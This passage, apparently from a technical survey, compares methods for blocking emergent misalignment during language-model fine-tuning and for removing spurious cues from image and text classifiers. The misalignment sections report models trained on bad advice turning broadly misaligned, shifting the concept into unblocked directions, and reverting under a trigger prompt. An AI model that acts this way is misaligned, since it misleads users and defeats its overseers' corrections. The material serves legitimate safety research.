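With a large λ, the share of misaligned answers fell from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty reduced misaligned answers from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence, and the model still learned to give wrong financial advice. The 20 latents also worked on other subjects. Averaged over six kinds of training data, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code, penalizing them reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the intended task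 by about 4%.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried random latents and latents chosen only because their activation had changed most. These reduced misalignment partially or not at all, so the steering test helped. The experiment shows that well-chosen SAE latents can block misalignment, but it can't show that the SAE was necessary, because none of the four rival methods in the main comparison used principal components.

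### Directions from a simple contrast

Two other studies found the unwanted directions without an SAE or the principal components of a fine-tuning difference. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf derived four directions from the differences between the two passes, before any fine-tuning.

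The table lists these methods alongside the SAE penalty. The studies used different models, training data and questions, so rates can be compared only within a row.

| Blocked directions | Misaligned answers without blocking | With blocking | With random directions | Intended task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 SAE latents, later layers frozen (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) | 38% | 3% | no reduction or a partial one | kept |
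| Difference of averages (Drake and Eberstadt) | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% | kept |
| Contrast of prompts (Nadaf) | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% | lost |

Random directions had almost no effect in the two contrast studies, so the reductions weren't a general effect of disturbing the model. Nadaf's result is the most complete but also the least useful as it stands. The fine-tuned model gave the bad advice it had learned in 90% of cases before the projection and never did afterwards. The same projection left a harmless fine-tune fully intact, but giving reckless advice is probably part of the concept that Nadaf deleted. Nadaf adds that the same alignment score is used to measure both misalignment and the intended task, so an intervention that raises the score will appear to destroy the task. A separate test of whether the model could still portray a bad adviser would have helped, but Nadaf didn't run it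 on this model.

Both contrast methods take little compute, but they require someone to name the concept first. That was easy here because researchers already knew about emergent misalignment. Examining the difference between two models could in principle reveal a concept that nobody suspected, but a person could often learn the same thing by asking the fine-tuned model general questions and reading its answers.

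### Timing and the sign of the change

Blocking seems to work much better during training than afterwards. When Nadaf applied the projection to a model that was already misaligned, it removed only 36% of the misalignment. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports a similar contrast for models that learned to write vulnerable code from examples marked "do not use". Setting four SAE latents to zero during fine-tuning cut the rate of vulnerable code to 0%, but doing so only during generation left it at 88%. Enkhbayar's result is weak evidence because the study covers models of at most 3 billion parameters, gives few training details and includes no run with random latents.

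The type of intervention matters too. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from the misaligned direction while it trained on bad medical advice, and its misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. They attribute this to the model compensating for the push. For example, if the activation along the direction is normally 2 and the training setup subtracts 5, the activation becomes −3. If a value of 2 helps with the task, training will adjust the weights until they produce 7, which remains when the subtraction stops after training. Projection avoids this problem because it sets the value to zero whatever the weights produce.

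The same reasoning supports a counterintuitive method called preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction during training and removes it afterwards. Because the added direction already produces the trait, training puts less pressure on the model's weights to encode it.

### Changing the prompt or the data instead

Inoculation prompting blocks unwanted traits with text alone. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each training example, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less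 surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in all contexts. This would also explain a control in the original study of insecure code, in which most of the misalignment disappeared when the examples presented the code as teaching material.

Inoculation prompting needs no SAE, no second model and no access to activations. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, it reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0% and raised the share of coherent code from 65% to 87%, while ablating the direction left 1.6% misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead found that their SAE penalty worked better than inoculation prompting at comparable levels of task performance. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the disagreement. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that prompts which elicit the bad behaviour more strongly also suppress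 it better after training, so a weak prompt understates the method's effect.

Adding data is an equally simple alternative. According to Nadaf, Casademunt and colleagues themselves found that adding 100 harmless answers to the training data worked as well as CAFT. This is a small addition compared with the 6,000 examples of insecure code in the original experiment. Nadaf concludes that CAFT is useful mainly when the training data can't be changed. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested whether such defences interfere with harmless learning. Mixing in other training data and inoculation prompting did not, but adding an "evil" direction during training, a form of preventative steering, sometimes stopped the model from improving at all.

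Riché and colleagues compared most of these methods in nine setups, using models from five families. Each dataset taught one trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. In one setup, they translated dangerous advice about extreme sports into French, and wanted the model to speak French without becoming misaligned. This is a better test than training on insecure code alone, because a method that prevents all learning does not pass.

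Riché and colleagues tested CAFT with principal components only. On average, it balanced keeping the good trait and suppressing the bad one less well than prompting, preventative steering and their own method. However, the confidence intervals were wide. The researchers also picked the best of three prompts for inoculation prompting and preventative steering in the four misalignment setups, but made no comparable selection for CAFT. They didn't test CAFT with SAE latents, so the results don't show whether latents would have done better than principal components.

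Inoculation prompting can leave a trait in the model that reappears in response to a trigger, a weakness CAFT was meant to avoid. Riché and colleagues found that a model trained with a prompt about being evil could become misaligned again when told that it was *not* evil. Inoculation prompting also depends on the model following the prompt during training. In three setups where the model couldn't or wouldn't show the trait on request, such as writing in an unfamiliar cipher or producing hate speech, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods and CAFT did slightly better. Preventative steering, which like inoculation prompting needs no SAE, succeeded in two of the three.

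### Finding a way around the block

Blocking a few directions doesn't stop a model from representing the same concept in other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment gradually returned when they trained for more epochs (passes through the data), even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model removed the misalignment again, so the model was producing the signal behind it at or before that layer, in directions outside the 20 latents.

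Ustaomeroglu and Qu then repeated the search on the model that had become misaligned again and found new latents that could steer it. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower during the longer training. SHIFT already faced the risk that a concept is spread over many latents, but a language model can also move the concept elsewhere during training. Their penalty doesn't fully stop a model from using the penalised latents, so we can't tell from this experiment how quickly CAFT's projection would fail. Projection guarantees only that training can't use the deleted directions, and a model with thousands of dimensions has many others.

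## Background and object cues in image datasets

Most of the cues in the text datasets were words, punctuation marks or fixed phrases, so a person could count or delete them. This is harder with photographs. The beach behind a turtle, for example, is made of pixels that differ from one picture to the next, and deleting it means editing the image. Image datasets are therefore a good place to look for an advantage of SAEs over simpler methods.

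*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses an SAE to list the visual cues that go with each class of a labelled dataset. One example comes from ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 75% of its images of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15% show an underwater scene, so a classifier trained on them may fail to recognise a turtle in the sea.

### Which latents a class needs

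ConceptScope builds on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and an image's vector has a high cosine similarity to the vector of a text that describes it. CLIP also cuts each image into small square patches and produces an activation vector for each patch, as a language model does for each token. Choi and Lim trained an SAE on the patch vectors of ImageNet without using the class labels. GPT-4o then described each latent from the images that activated it most. These descriptions are for human readers, and the later steps don't use them.

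For each class, ConceptScope sorts the latents into three types. Target latents represent what makes an image a member of the class, such as a turtle's shell. Context latents represent everything else. Bias latents are the context latents that are unusually prominent in the class, such as one that represents the beach in turtle images.

Separating target from context takes an experiment on the pixels. A latent is active on some patches and not on others, which gives a rough mask of where its concept c appears in image x. Choi and Lim compare the whole image with a copy that lacks the masked region and a copy that contains nothing else:

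N(c, y) = average of [P(y | x) / P(y | x without c)]

S(c, y) = average of [P(y | only c) / P(y | x)]

Both averages run over all images of class y. P(y | x) is the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the image and the class name, not a probability. The concept's necessity, N, exceeds 1 if the image matches the class name less well without the concept. Its sufficiency, S, is close to 1 if the concept alone matches the class name almost as well as the whole image does. The alignment score is their average, A = (N + S) / 2.

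The following similarities to "sea turtle" are invented.

| Version of the image | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.30 |
| Without the shell | 0.20 |
| Only the shell | 0.27 |
| Without the beach | 0.29 |
| Only the beach | 0.18 |

The shell has a necessity of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 and a sufficiency of 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9, so its alignment score is 1.2. The beach has a necessity of 1.03 and a sufficiency of 0.6, so its alignment score is 0.82.

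A latent counts as a target for a class if its score is at least the mean plus α standard deviations of all latents' scores for that class. A higher α makes the test stricter. If the mean is 0.85, the standard deviation is 0.1 and α is 2, the threshold is 1.05, so the shell is a target and the beach is context.

A latent's strength is its average activation over all images of the class. A context latent is a bias if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean strength of the class's context latents. For example, if the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the threshold is 0.07, so a beach latent with a strength of 0.40 is a bias and a forest latent with a strength of 0.03 is not.

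ConceptScope needs class labels to group the images, but no confound labels. It uses CLIP's text matching instead of SHIFT's human judge. This saves human effort, but CLIP was trained on web images, where turtles and beaches probably appear together too. If the vector for "sea turtle" is close to the vectors of empty beaches, the beach gets a high sufficiency score, and ConceptScope could mistake it for a target concept.

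CLIP associates objects with their backgrounds. In *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026) tested it on Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds in the training set have a matching background of water or land. Given only the class names, one version of CLIP correctly classified only 32% of the images in its worst group, where each group is a combination of bird type and background.

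The strength threshold has a different problem, because it compares latents only within each class. A latent for blurred backgrounds could be strong in every class and count as a bias in all of them without helping to predict any label. Comparing a latent's averages between classes, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for text, avoids this.

### Tests on known and unknown biases

Choi and Lim first checked that the latents track visible concepts. On six labelled datasets covering objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions, the best latent for each concept had an average F1 of 0.72. In their baseline, one model captioned each image and a language model decided whether the caption implied the concept. The baseline reached 0.58 with the better of two captioning models, partly because captions used general terms such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern. The comparison favours the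 SAE because Choi and Lim used labelled training images to choose each latent and its threshold, but not to tune the baseline.

The researchers then tested ConceptScope on datasets with known biases. Each class in the training data has a typical cue, and the test data include images of one class with the cue of another. A method picks ten test images that it associates with each cue, and its score is the share of those images that contain the cue. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender, and NICO++, where they varied how strongly class and cue were correlated.

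| Test data | ConceptScope | ViG-Bias | FACTS | DOMINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| NICO++, weakest correlation | 72.9% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 24.0% |
| NICO++, middle correlation | 73.1% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 24.0% |
| NICO++, strongest correlation | 74.0% | 65.0% | 61.0% | 24.0% |

Waterbirds and CelebA are too easy to reveal differences between the best three methods. On NICO++, ConceptScope leads by 6 to 13 points, though about a quarter of the images it picks are still wrong.

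The competing methods train a classifier and look for groups of images on which it fails. They can find a cue only if the test data contain exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. ConceptScope measures the correlation directly in the training images, so in principle it also works when the cue and the class always appear together.

The score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a method that found the right cue for each class along with ten irrelevant ones would score just as well as one that found only the right cue. The table also has no baseline that looks for cues in CLIP's vectors or in captions without training a classifier, so it can't show how much the SAE itself contributed.

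On datasets without known biases, ConceptScope found an average of 2.45 bias latents per class, few enough for a person to review. In ImageNet and the scene dataset SUN397, it found that necklaces were associated with mannequins, "bridegroom" with East Asian settings, and "ice skating rink" with New York City.

To see whether such cues affect classifiers, Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's validation images into four groups by whether the target and bias latents were stronger or weaker than usual for the class. They tested 34 classifiers on these groups. Accuracy was highest when both latents were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower still when only the bias was strong, and lowest when both were weak. This fits the idea that classifiers rely on the cues. But images without the usual surroundings may also be harder for other reasons, such as an odd angle or poor light. Choi and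 Lim didn't rule this out by removing the cue from images.

### Neurons that people could read

Three years earlier, *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) presented a similar list of cues for ImageNet, made without an SAE. The list came from the neurons of a network trained on images with small distortions designed to fool it. This training makes it easier to see which part of an image a neuron responds to.

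For each class, researchers took the five neurons that contributed most to the class's score. Reviewers looked at the five images that activated each neuron most, along with heatmaps and copies altered to exaggerate what the neuron detected. They marked each neuron as core or spurious for that class. A neuron that detects flowers, for example, is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. Of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs, the reviewers marked 630 as spurious, across 357 classes.

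The spurious neurons then ranked the images of each class:

spuriosity of x = average over the spurious neurons of (activation on x − class mean) / class standard deviation

Images of otters rank high when the otter is in water and low when it is on land. All 89 classifiers tested did worse on low-ranking images. Retraining a classifier's last layer on the low-ranking images largely closed the gap with little loss of accuracy.

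In some classes, classifiers instead did worse when the cue was strong. There, the cue was more closely tied to another class, and on inspection many of the high-ranking images were mislabelled or contained several objects. The ranking therefore helped flag label errors as well as cues. Confident learning would probably flag many of the same images.

The method also works on new datasets. Wang and colleagues kept the neurons fixed, trained only a new last layer and looked at which neurons it used. On Waterbirds they found neurons for backgrounds, as expected. On CelebA they found that skin colour was correlated with hair colour, a bias that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported for this dataset. So neurons can also reveal unsuspected cues, but finding them takes people's time. ConceptScope uses latents instead of neurons and CLIP instead of people. Choi and Lim didn't compare its lists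 with lists made from neurons, so it's unclear whether latents work better than neurons or whether the only improvement is the automation.

### Muting latents in a finished classifier

In April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues described a way to remove a cue from a trained image classifier without retraining it (*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*). They trained an SAE on the activations just before the classifier's last layer. For each latent, they computed the correlation between its activation and a label that is 1 for images that contain the cue and 0 for the others. They then zeroed the 1% of latents with the highest correlation and passed the SAE's reconstruction to the unchanged last layer.

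Unlike SHIFT, the method needs confound labels, which make up the list s. It is called "weakly supervised" because it needs only a few of them. The researchers used 25 to 200 labelled images from each of the four groups. In a second version, they labelled images from only one class, such as benign tumours with and without bandages.

The experiments used two older image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin tumours. In ISIC, half of the benign tumours appear with coloured bandages, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do. The competing methods also use confound labels. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a set in which all groups are equally common, and SUBG discards images until the groups are the same size. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

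| Dataset and network | Labels per group | Untouched | Muted latents | DFR | SUBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, AlexNet | 25 | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 200 | 38.6 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 66.5 |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 25 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 200 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 58.1 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 25 | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 200 | 20.2 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 72.1 |
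| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 25 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 200 | 67.9 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.2 |

Muting did best when labels were scarce, especially for ResNet-50 on ISIC. With 25 labels per group, DFR made that classifier worse, probably because it had to fit a layer of weights to 100 images. Muting uses the labels only to rank latents, which takes less information. With 200 labels per group, muting's advantage mostly disappeared, and on Waterbirds with AlexNet, DFR did better at every number of labels.

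Small differences in the table mean little because each test group had only 100 images, which gives a score of 75% a margin of error of about 8 points. The spreads that Ahsan and colleagues report are much narrower because they measure variation between repeated runs on the same test images.

The experiment also omits the most relevant simple baseline. With 50 labelled images, someone could subtract the average activations of the images without bandages from the average of those with them, then project out the resulting direction. The paper argues that muting the network's own neurons would be catastrophic, since each one mixes several concepts, but doesn't report testing this. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, it reports that accuracy stayed on a plateau until the researchers had muted over 70% of the latents. This helps anyone without a validation set, because the exact number muted matters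 little within that range. It also suggests that most of the latents hardly matter for distinguishing two kinds of bird.

### Removing a concept from CLIP

DIAL, the method of Yalavarthi and colleagues, is also based on an SAE, but it uses neither class labels nor confound labels. It corrects CLIP when CLIP works as a classifier by comparing an image with prompts such as "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair". A user names the cue, for example "male" and "female". CLIP itself then sorts the images by that cue, which replaces the labels. Each latent gets the score

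S = (average activation on "male" images − average on the others) × cos(latent's direction, vector of "a photo of a male")

which adapts the attribution score that Karvonen and colleagues used for text. DIAL keeps enough top latents to cover a set fraction of the total score and projects their directions out of the image vectors, fully or in part.

It does this only for suspicious images, meaning those closer to the centre of another predicted class or whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different prediction. A variant, DIAL+, doesn't need a named cue. It sets each latent to zero in turn and removes those that flip the prediction for the largest number of suspicious images. Nobody checks whether these latents are irrelevant, so DIAL+ could remove a relevant one, such as a latent for feathers.

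The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last three columns show competing methods that don't use an SAE. TIE shifts image vectors along directions computed from prompts about the cue. The version here uses no labels but needs extra data to set the size of the shift. Ideal Words averages prompts that combine each class with each cue, and Orth-Cali uses a projection to remove the cue's direction.

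| Dataset and CLIP version | Untouched | DIAL | DIAL+ | TIE | Ideal Words | Orth-Cali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 52.8 | 42.3 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 41.4 | 21.4 |
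| COVID-19 X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.2 | 23.5 | 44.8 |

DIAL or DIAL+ is the best of these methods in four of the six rows. On Waterbirds with the smaller CLIP, all three other methods beat DIAL, and DIAL+ brought almost no improvement. The researchers suggest that "land background" and "water background" are too varied for a short prompt to capture. The gain on COVID-19 equals one more correct image in a group of 29.

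Part of DIAL+'s improvement comes from selecting suspicious images, a step that doesn't involve the SAE. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, DIAL+ reached 69.2% with the selection and 51.6% when it treated every image. The lower score is worse than that of either Ideal Words or Orth-Cali. Nobody has applied the same selection to the competing methods.

The type of SAE also mattered a lot. On Waterbirds, a Matryoshka SAE gave 68.7%, a JumpReLU SAE 56.0% and a BatchTopK SAE 41.5%. On the X-rays, the other two types gave 34.5% and 20.7%, both worse than unmodified CLIP. Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing cues from text classifiers. DIAL chooses its other settings without labels, but the researchers set the search ranges separately for each dataset and CLIP version, and they acknowledge that the results depend on these ranges.

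### Ten components instead of thousands

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) removed cues from a trained classifier using only class labels. For each class, they cut the images into patches and applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead of an SAE. NMF is an older technique that writes each activation vector as a sum of a few components with no negative amounts. On Waterbirds, ten components per class were enough for one to represent backgrounds.

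They identify the spurious components from the classifier's mistakes. When a classifier mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the bird is in the picture, so the missing evidence is more likely to be water. When it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the misleading evidence is probably water too. The method works as follows:

1. Take an image that the classifier got wrong and compute which change in its activations would most reduce the error.
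2. Change the activations in that direction, leaving the classifier's weights alone.
3. Split the activations into components before and after the change, and note which components appeared or disappeared.
4. For each component, average two shares: how often it appeared in images that the classifier had wrongly left out of the class, and how often it disappeared from images that the classifier had wrongly put in. (An appearance counts against a disappearance in both shares.)

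A component counts as spurious if this average exceeds 0.55. The researchers then subtract its contribution from the activations of new images and rescale them to their original length.

On Waterbirds with ResNet-18, suppression raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random components gave 43.7%. On CelebA with ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random components gave 45.4%, but with a spread of 17.9 points, so this control is much less convincing. On coloured digits, a toy dataset where colour predicts the digit, suppression didn't help and usually hurt. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the components for colour also contained information about the digit's shape.

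The method's main limit is that it needs the classifier to make mistakes. It has little to work with when the classifier makes few errors on the available images, and it would have almost nothing if the cue and class always coincided in those images.

### Images that sit with the wrong class

Correction can also start from a classifier's mistakes, without searching for components. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a strong cue pulls the exceptions in a class towards the wrong class. Its method, NSF, uses this effect to correct a classifier with only class labels.

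Suppose two numbers describe each bird picture. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1.5 for a water background and −1.5 for a land background. If 95% of backgrounds match the bird, the average waterbird picture is at (1, 1.35) and the average landbird picture is at (−1, −1.35). A waterbird on land is at (1, −1.5), which is closer to the landbird average (squared distance 4.02) than to the waterbird average (8.12).

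In this model, with a background of strength B that matches the bird in a share ρ of pictures, the exceptions are closer to the wrong class whenever

(2ρ − 1)·B² > 1

B must exceed 1.05 when ρ is 0.95. When ρ is 0.6, B must exceed 2.24, so the background must be more than twice as strong a signal as the bird. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not suit weaker biases.

NSF splits each class into typical pictures, which cluster with their own class, and exceptional pictures, which don't, then averages the two groups with equal weight. For waterbirds this gives the midpoint of (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5), which is (1, 0), so the background cancels out. NSF then learns one scaling factor for each number in the activation vector to bring all pictures closer to these averages, which shrinks the background and keeps the bird. Finally, it trains a new last layer on equal numbers of typical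 and exceptional pictures. These steps take seconds once the activations are available.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from several of the same researchers, introduces a method called CHORD. Several ready-made networks each propose exceptions, because a cue that is hard to isolate in one network may stand out in another. CHORD accepts a proposed exception only if it also sits with the wrong class in the classifier being corrected, and returns to its own class once a scaling step has shrunk the difference between the two halves. On CelebA, replacing the proposals of six networks with random ones cut worst-group accuracy from 89.1% to 75.3%.

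The next table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, before and after correction for methods that used ResNet-50 on Waterbirds or CelebA. It leaves out DIAL's scores because DIAL used versions of CLIP. A dash means the researchers used another network or dataset.

| Method | SAE | Confound labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muted latents | yes | 200 images per group | 67.9 → 83.6 | – |
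| Suppressed NMF components | no | none | – | 43.4 → 53.8 |
| NSF | no | none | 72.6 → 91.1 | 47.2 → 84.3 |
| CHORD | no | none | 72.6 → 93.1 | 47.2 → 89.1 |
| DFR | no | validation set | 72.6 → 92.9 | 47.2 → 88.3 |
| Group DRO | no | training and validation sets | 72.6 → 91.4 | 47.2 → 88.9 |

The scores for muted latents come from a separate study with its own small test set and a weaker starting classifier, so the gap of 8 to 10 points behind NSF and CHORD isn't a fair comparison. Both groups of researchers report DFR, which allows a rough comparison. Muting latents matched DFR in its own study (83.6% against 83.4%), and CHORD matched DFR's published score (93.1% against 92.9%). This suggests the two methods are about equally effective on Waterbirds, but CHORD doesn't need confound labels.

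NSF and CHORD output a corrected classifier and a set of exceptional images without identifying the cue. To find it, a person has to look at those images or at heatmaps of the regions the classifier relied on. NSF's heatmaps highlighted backgrounds in Waterbirds and medical devices in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. On CheXpert, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, close to the 74.5% that Group DRO reached with group labels.

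The methods also depend on examples that break the correlation. SHIFT's training biographies contained none, so there would have been no female professors to group with the nurses. Muted latents and DIAL don't need the classifier to make mistakes, but the muting method needs labelled images with and without the cue, and DIAL needs either a user who can name the cue or enough suspicious images to find it.

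### Images and text compared

SAEs are probably slightly more useful for finding cues in images than in text. In text, word counts found or would have found most of the cues, and they need no model. The nearest equivalent for images is to count the words in generated captions, but captions missed many concepts that latents caught. Latents also show where in an image a concept appears, so ConceptScope can remove a beach, for example, and measure the effect without anyone outlining it by hand.

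Methods other than SAEs can also get such concepts from images. The specially trained image network had neurons clear enough for people to make 5,000 sorting judgments, and NMF gave usable background components with ten per class. In the text model that Marks and colleagues studied, however, people found neurons much harder to interpret than latents.

The evidence doesn't favour SAEs for removing spurious correlations in images. The best scores on Waterbirds and CelebA without confound labels come from methods that don't use a dictionary. One of them, CHORD, also improved worst-group accuracy on text, from 57.1% to 80.5% on CivilComments, where the cue is a mention of a demographic group, and from 68.1% to 75.3% on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the cue is negation. No study has run the same SAE method and the same competing methods on both images and text, so any comparison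 between the two rests on separate experiments.

The kind of cue may matter more than whether the data are images or text. An SAE on patches or tokens works best when the cue is concentrated in a few of them. Gender was easy to remove from the biographies because much of it was in the pronouns. In CelebA it is spread over hair, make-up, lips and the shape of the forehead, and Vitry and colleagues found no single component for it. Their components captured hair length, eye make-up and the colour of the backdrop, each of which carries some information about gender. A background of water or bamboo fills whole patches, so on Waterbirds a single component could represent it.

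## Whether sparse autoencoders add a capability or save effort

In several of the text datasets, researchers first noticed a cue or bad labels through an SAE latent, and in nearly every case a simpler method later found the same thing or probably would have. Researchers who agree on these facts still disagree about what they mean for SAEs. Much of the disagreement began with a large comparison of probes that wasn't mainly about finding faults in datasets.

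### Three readings of the same results

For each of 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the probe with the best validation score from five ordinary kinds, then chose again with SAE probes included. An SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Including them also gave no average gain when training data was scarce or classes were very unequal.

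Peng and colleagues accept these numbers but deny that they count against using SAEs for discovery. In all 113 tasks, someone had already chosen the concept to detect, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Wu and colleagues (2025), whose evaluation Peng and colleagues also discuss, started from a list of 500 concepts, and simple baselines such as prompting a language model detected them better than an SAE did. In discovery, the researcher is trying to find out which concept matters. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines.

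Peng and colleagues' best evidence is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues built to find patterns that predict a label. Its hypotheses beat those from prompting a language model, from topic models and from counts of word sequences, and people rated them as more helpful. The two papers share several authors. Peng and colleagues also mention two possible objections to their view, that the most important problems involve known concepts and that the division between known and unknown is too neat.

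Kantamneni and colleagues agree that interpreting data is a promising use for SAEs, but they emphasise that baselines reproduced the findings they made with SAEs. They see a practical advantage in the existing tools for browsing latents. They also see a theoretical advantage, because latents separate cues that a probe blends. The two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, suggest that SAEs might outperform baselines on a benchmark that requires people to do a lot of interpretive work in a short time. If so, SAEs mainly save effort, though they may add a capability when the strongest cue hides another.

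Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a different standard, reasoning that if SAEs are to be useful for ambitious goals, they should already make something possible that isn't easy now. Their SAE probes failed that test on harmful requests, so the team cut back its research on SAEs and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It kept SAEs for exploratory debugging, such as its own dataset cleaning, and expects them to remain useful in some situations.

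The probing results imply that an SAE search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Checking a named concept without the SAE, as Peng and colleagues suggest, reveals false alarms but can't reveal a concept that has no latent. Smith and colleagues measured what their SAE left out by training probes on its reconstructions. On familiar data, these probes did 0.002 worse than probes trained on the original activations, and on unfamiliar data they did 0.048 worse. Smith and colleagues also found no single latent for harmful intent that matched the direction an ordinary probe learned.

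### One blended direction against a list of latents

Because an ordinary probe gives a single score, a strong cue can hide a weaker one. This does little harm when the strong cue is the spurious one, as the full stops were in the ChatGPT data, but it matters when a legitimate signal hides a spurious cue. In Anthropic's data on biological weapons, a classifier's score presumably depended mostly on dangerous content and less on requests for academic formatting. Someone reading the texts with the most extreme scores might see only the biology. The sparse autoencoder avoided this problem because it had a separate latent for formatting.

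The list of latents also has a weakness, because one cue can take up many places on it. In the professor and nurse experiment, many of the latents responded to gendered pronouns or names, so a second, weaker cue could have been far down the list.

A probe's errors can also separate a spurious cue from legitimate evidence. Suppose that 90% of AI texts and 26% of human texts end in a full stop, and that a probe relies on nothing else. It will misclassify the 26% of human texts that end in a full stop and correctly classify the rest. Comparing these two groups makes the cue obvious, and because people wrote every text in both groups, the real differences between human and AI writing don't obscure it. The split would be less clean if the probe also used other evidence.

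This method works only if the probe makes mistakes, and the more closely a cue matches the label, the fewer it makes. Smith and colleagues' ordinary probe was almost perfect even on new data, so there would have been almost no mistakes to examine.

Clustering is less suited to finding spurious correlations because ordinary text embeddings usually group documents by whatever differs most between them. That tends to be topic, so a trailing space or a stock phrase would rarely form its own cluster. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to control the grouping by keeping only the latents whose descriptions resemble a chosen phrase, such as "tone", and clustering documents by the overlap between their active latents. If one text has latents 1, 2 and 3 and another has 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four distinct latents, so the overlap is 0.5. However, the user must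 already suspect that tone matters to choose that phrase.

A language model can produce a list of separate cues without an SAE. In *UNMASK*, a language model reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't necessary for the task. For each pattern, it writes a description, a short justification and a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the text ends in a space. Each test does exactly what its code specifies, whereas an SAE latent's description isn't guaranteed to match the texts that activate the latent.

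This approach is limited to cues that the language model identifies and that code can express. A trailing space is easy to test for, but the model can easily miss it. No short line of code detects sarcasm, though a language model could judge each text instead, using more compute. SAEs are therefore not the only way to separate cues, but their candidates come from a fixed dictionary instead of someone's guesses about the particular dataset, and they include concepts with no simple textual rule.

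### Baselines that came after the answer

Kantamneni and colleagues ran both of their dataset baselines after the SAE had shown them what was wrong. Researchers who already know a cue exists can interpret the results more easily, and they know to keep testing methods until one reveals it.

Suppose that five sensible checks each have an independent 30% chance of revealing a particular cue. Someone who later tries all five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one baseline that works, while someone who runs a single routine check on a new dataset has a 70% chance of missing the cue. A successful baseline is therefore little evidence of how often people would have found the cue without an SAE.

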